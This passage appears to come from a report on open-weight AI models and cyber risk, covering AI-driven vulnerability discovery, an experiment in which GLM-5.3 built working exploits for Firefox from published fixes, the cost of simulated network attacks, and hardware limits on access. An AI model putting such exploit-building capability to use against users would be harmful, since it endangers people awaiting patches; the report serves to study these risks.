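Defenders used the time. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures of software flaws had risen sharply after Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. Some of this work would have happened anyway, because a large organized search with good older models would also have found many flaws.

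Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Mozilla publishes some repairs to its Firefox browser in its public code before it sends them to users. In a controlled experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such repairs to work out the flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Every repair that Glasswing prompts could therefore help attackers while users wait for it. A four-month head start is also of little use for software that people update once a year.

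That autumn, so many serious software flaws were disclosed that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a commentator who has long supported open models, took this as a reason to reconsider how dangerous they are. He also noted that more people were working to repair the internet's software, and that a strained emergency response might mean the system was working. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because they can result from defenders finding old flaws as well as from attackers using them. Nobody can say how much worse the autumn would have been if anyone could have downloaded Mythos Preview in April.

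### Weights without the hardware

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models on the day they come out. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. Renting them at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost $128 an hour, or about $92,000 for a month of continuous use. Companies and governments can easily afford that, but most petty criminals and volunteers who maintain free software can't. Commey therefore dates access to such a model from when an actor has both the weights and the hardware to run it.

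Models that people can run on home computers lag further behind the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A capability that was dangerous when it first appeared may still be dangerous when it reaches home computers, even though the leading models have improved by then.

People without the hardware can also pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. This can cost far less than using a closed model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A hosting company can keep records and refuse customers, as the developer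 of a closed model can, but its customers can switch to another host or rent processors and run the model themselves.
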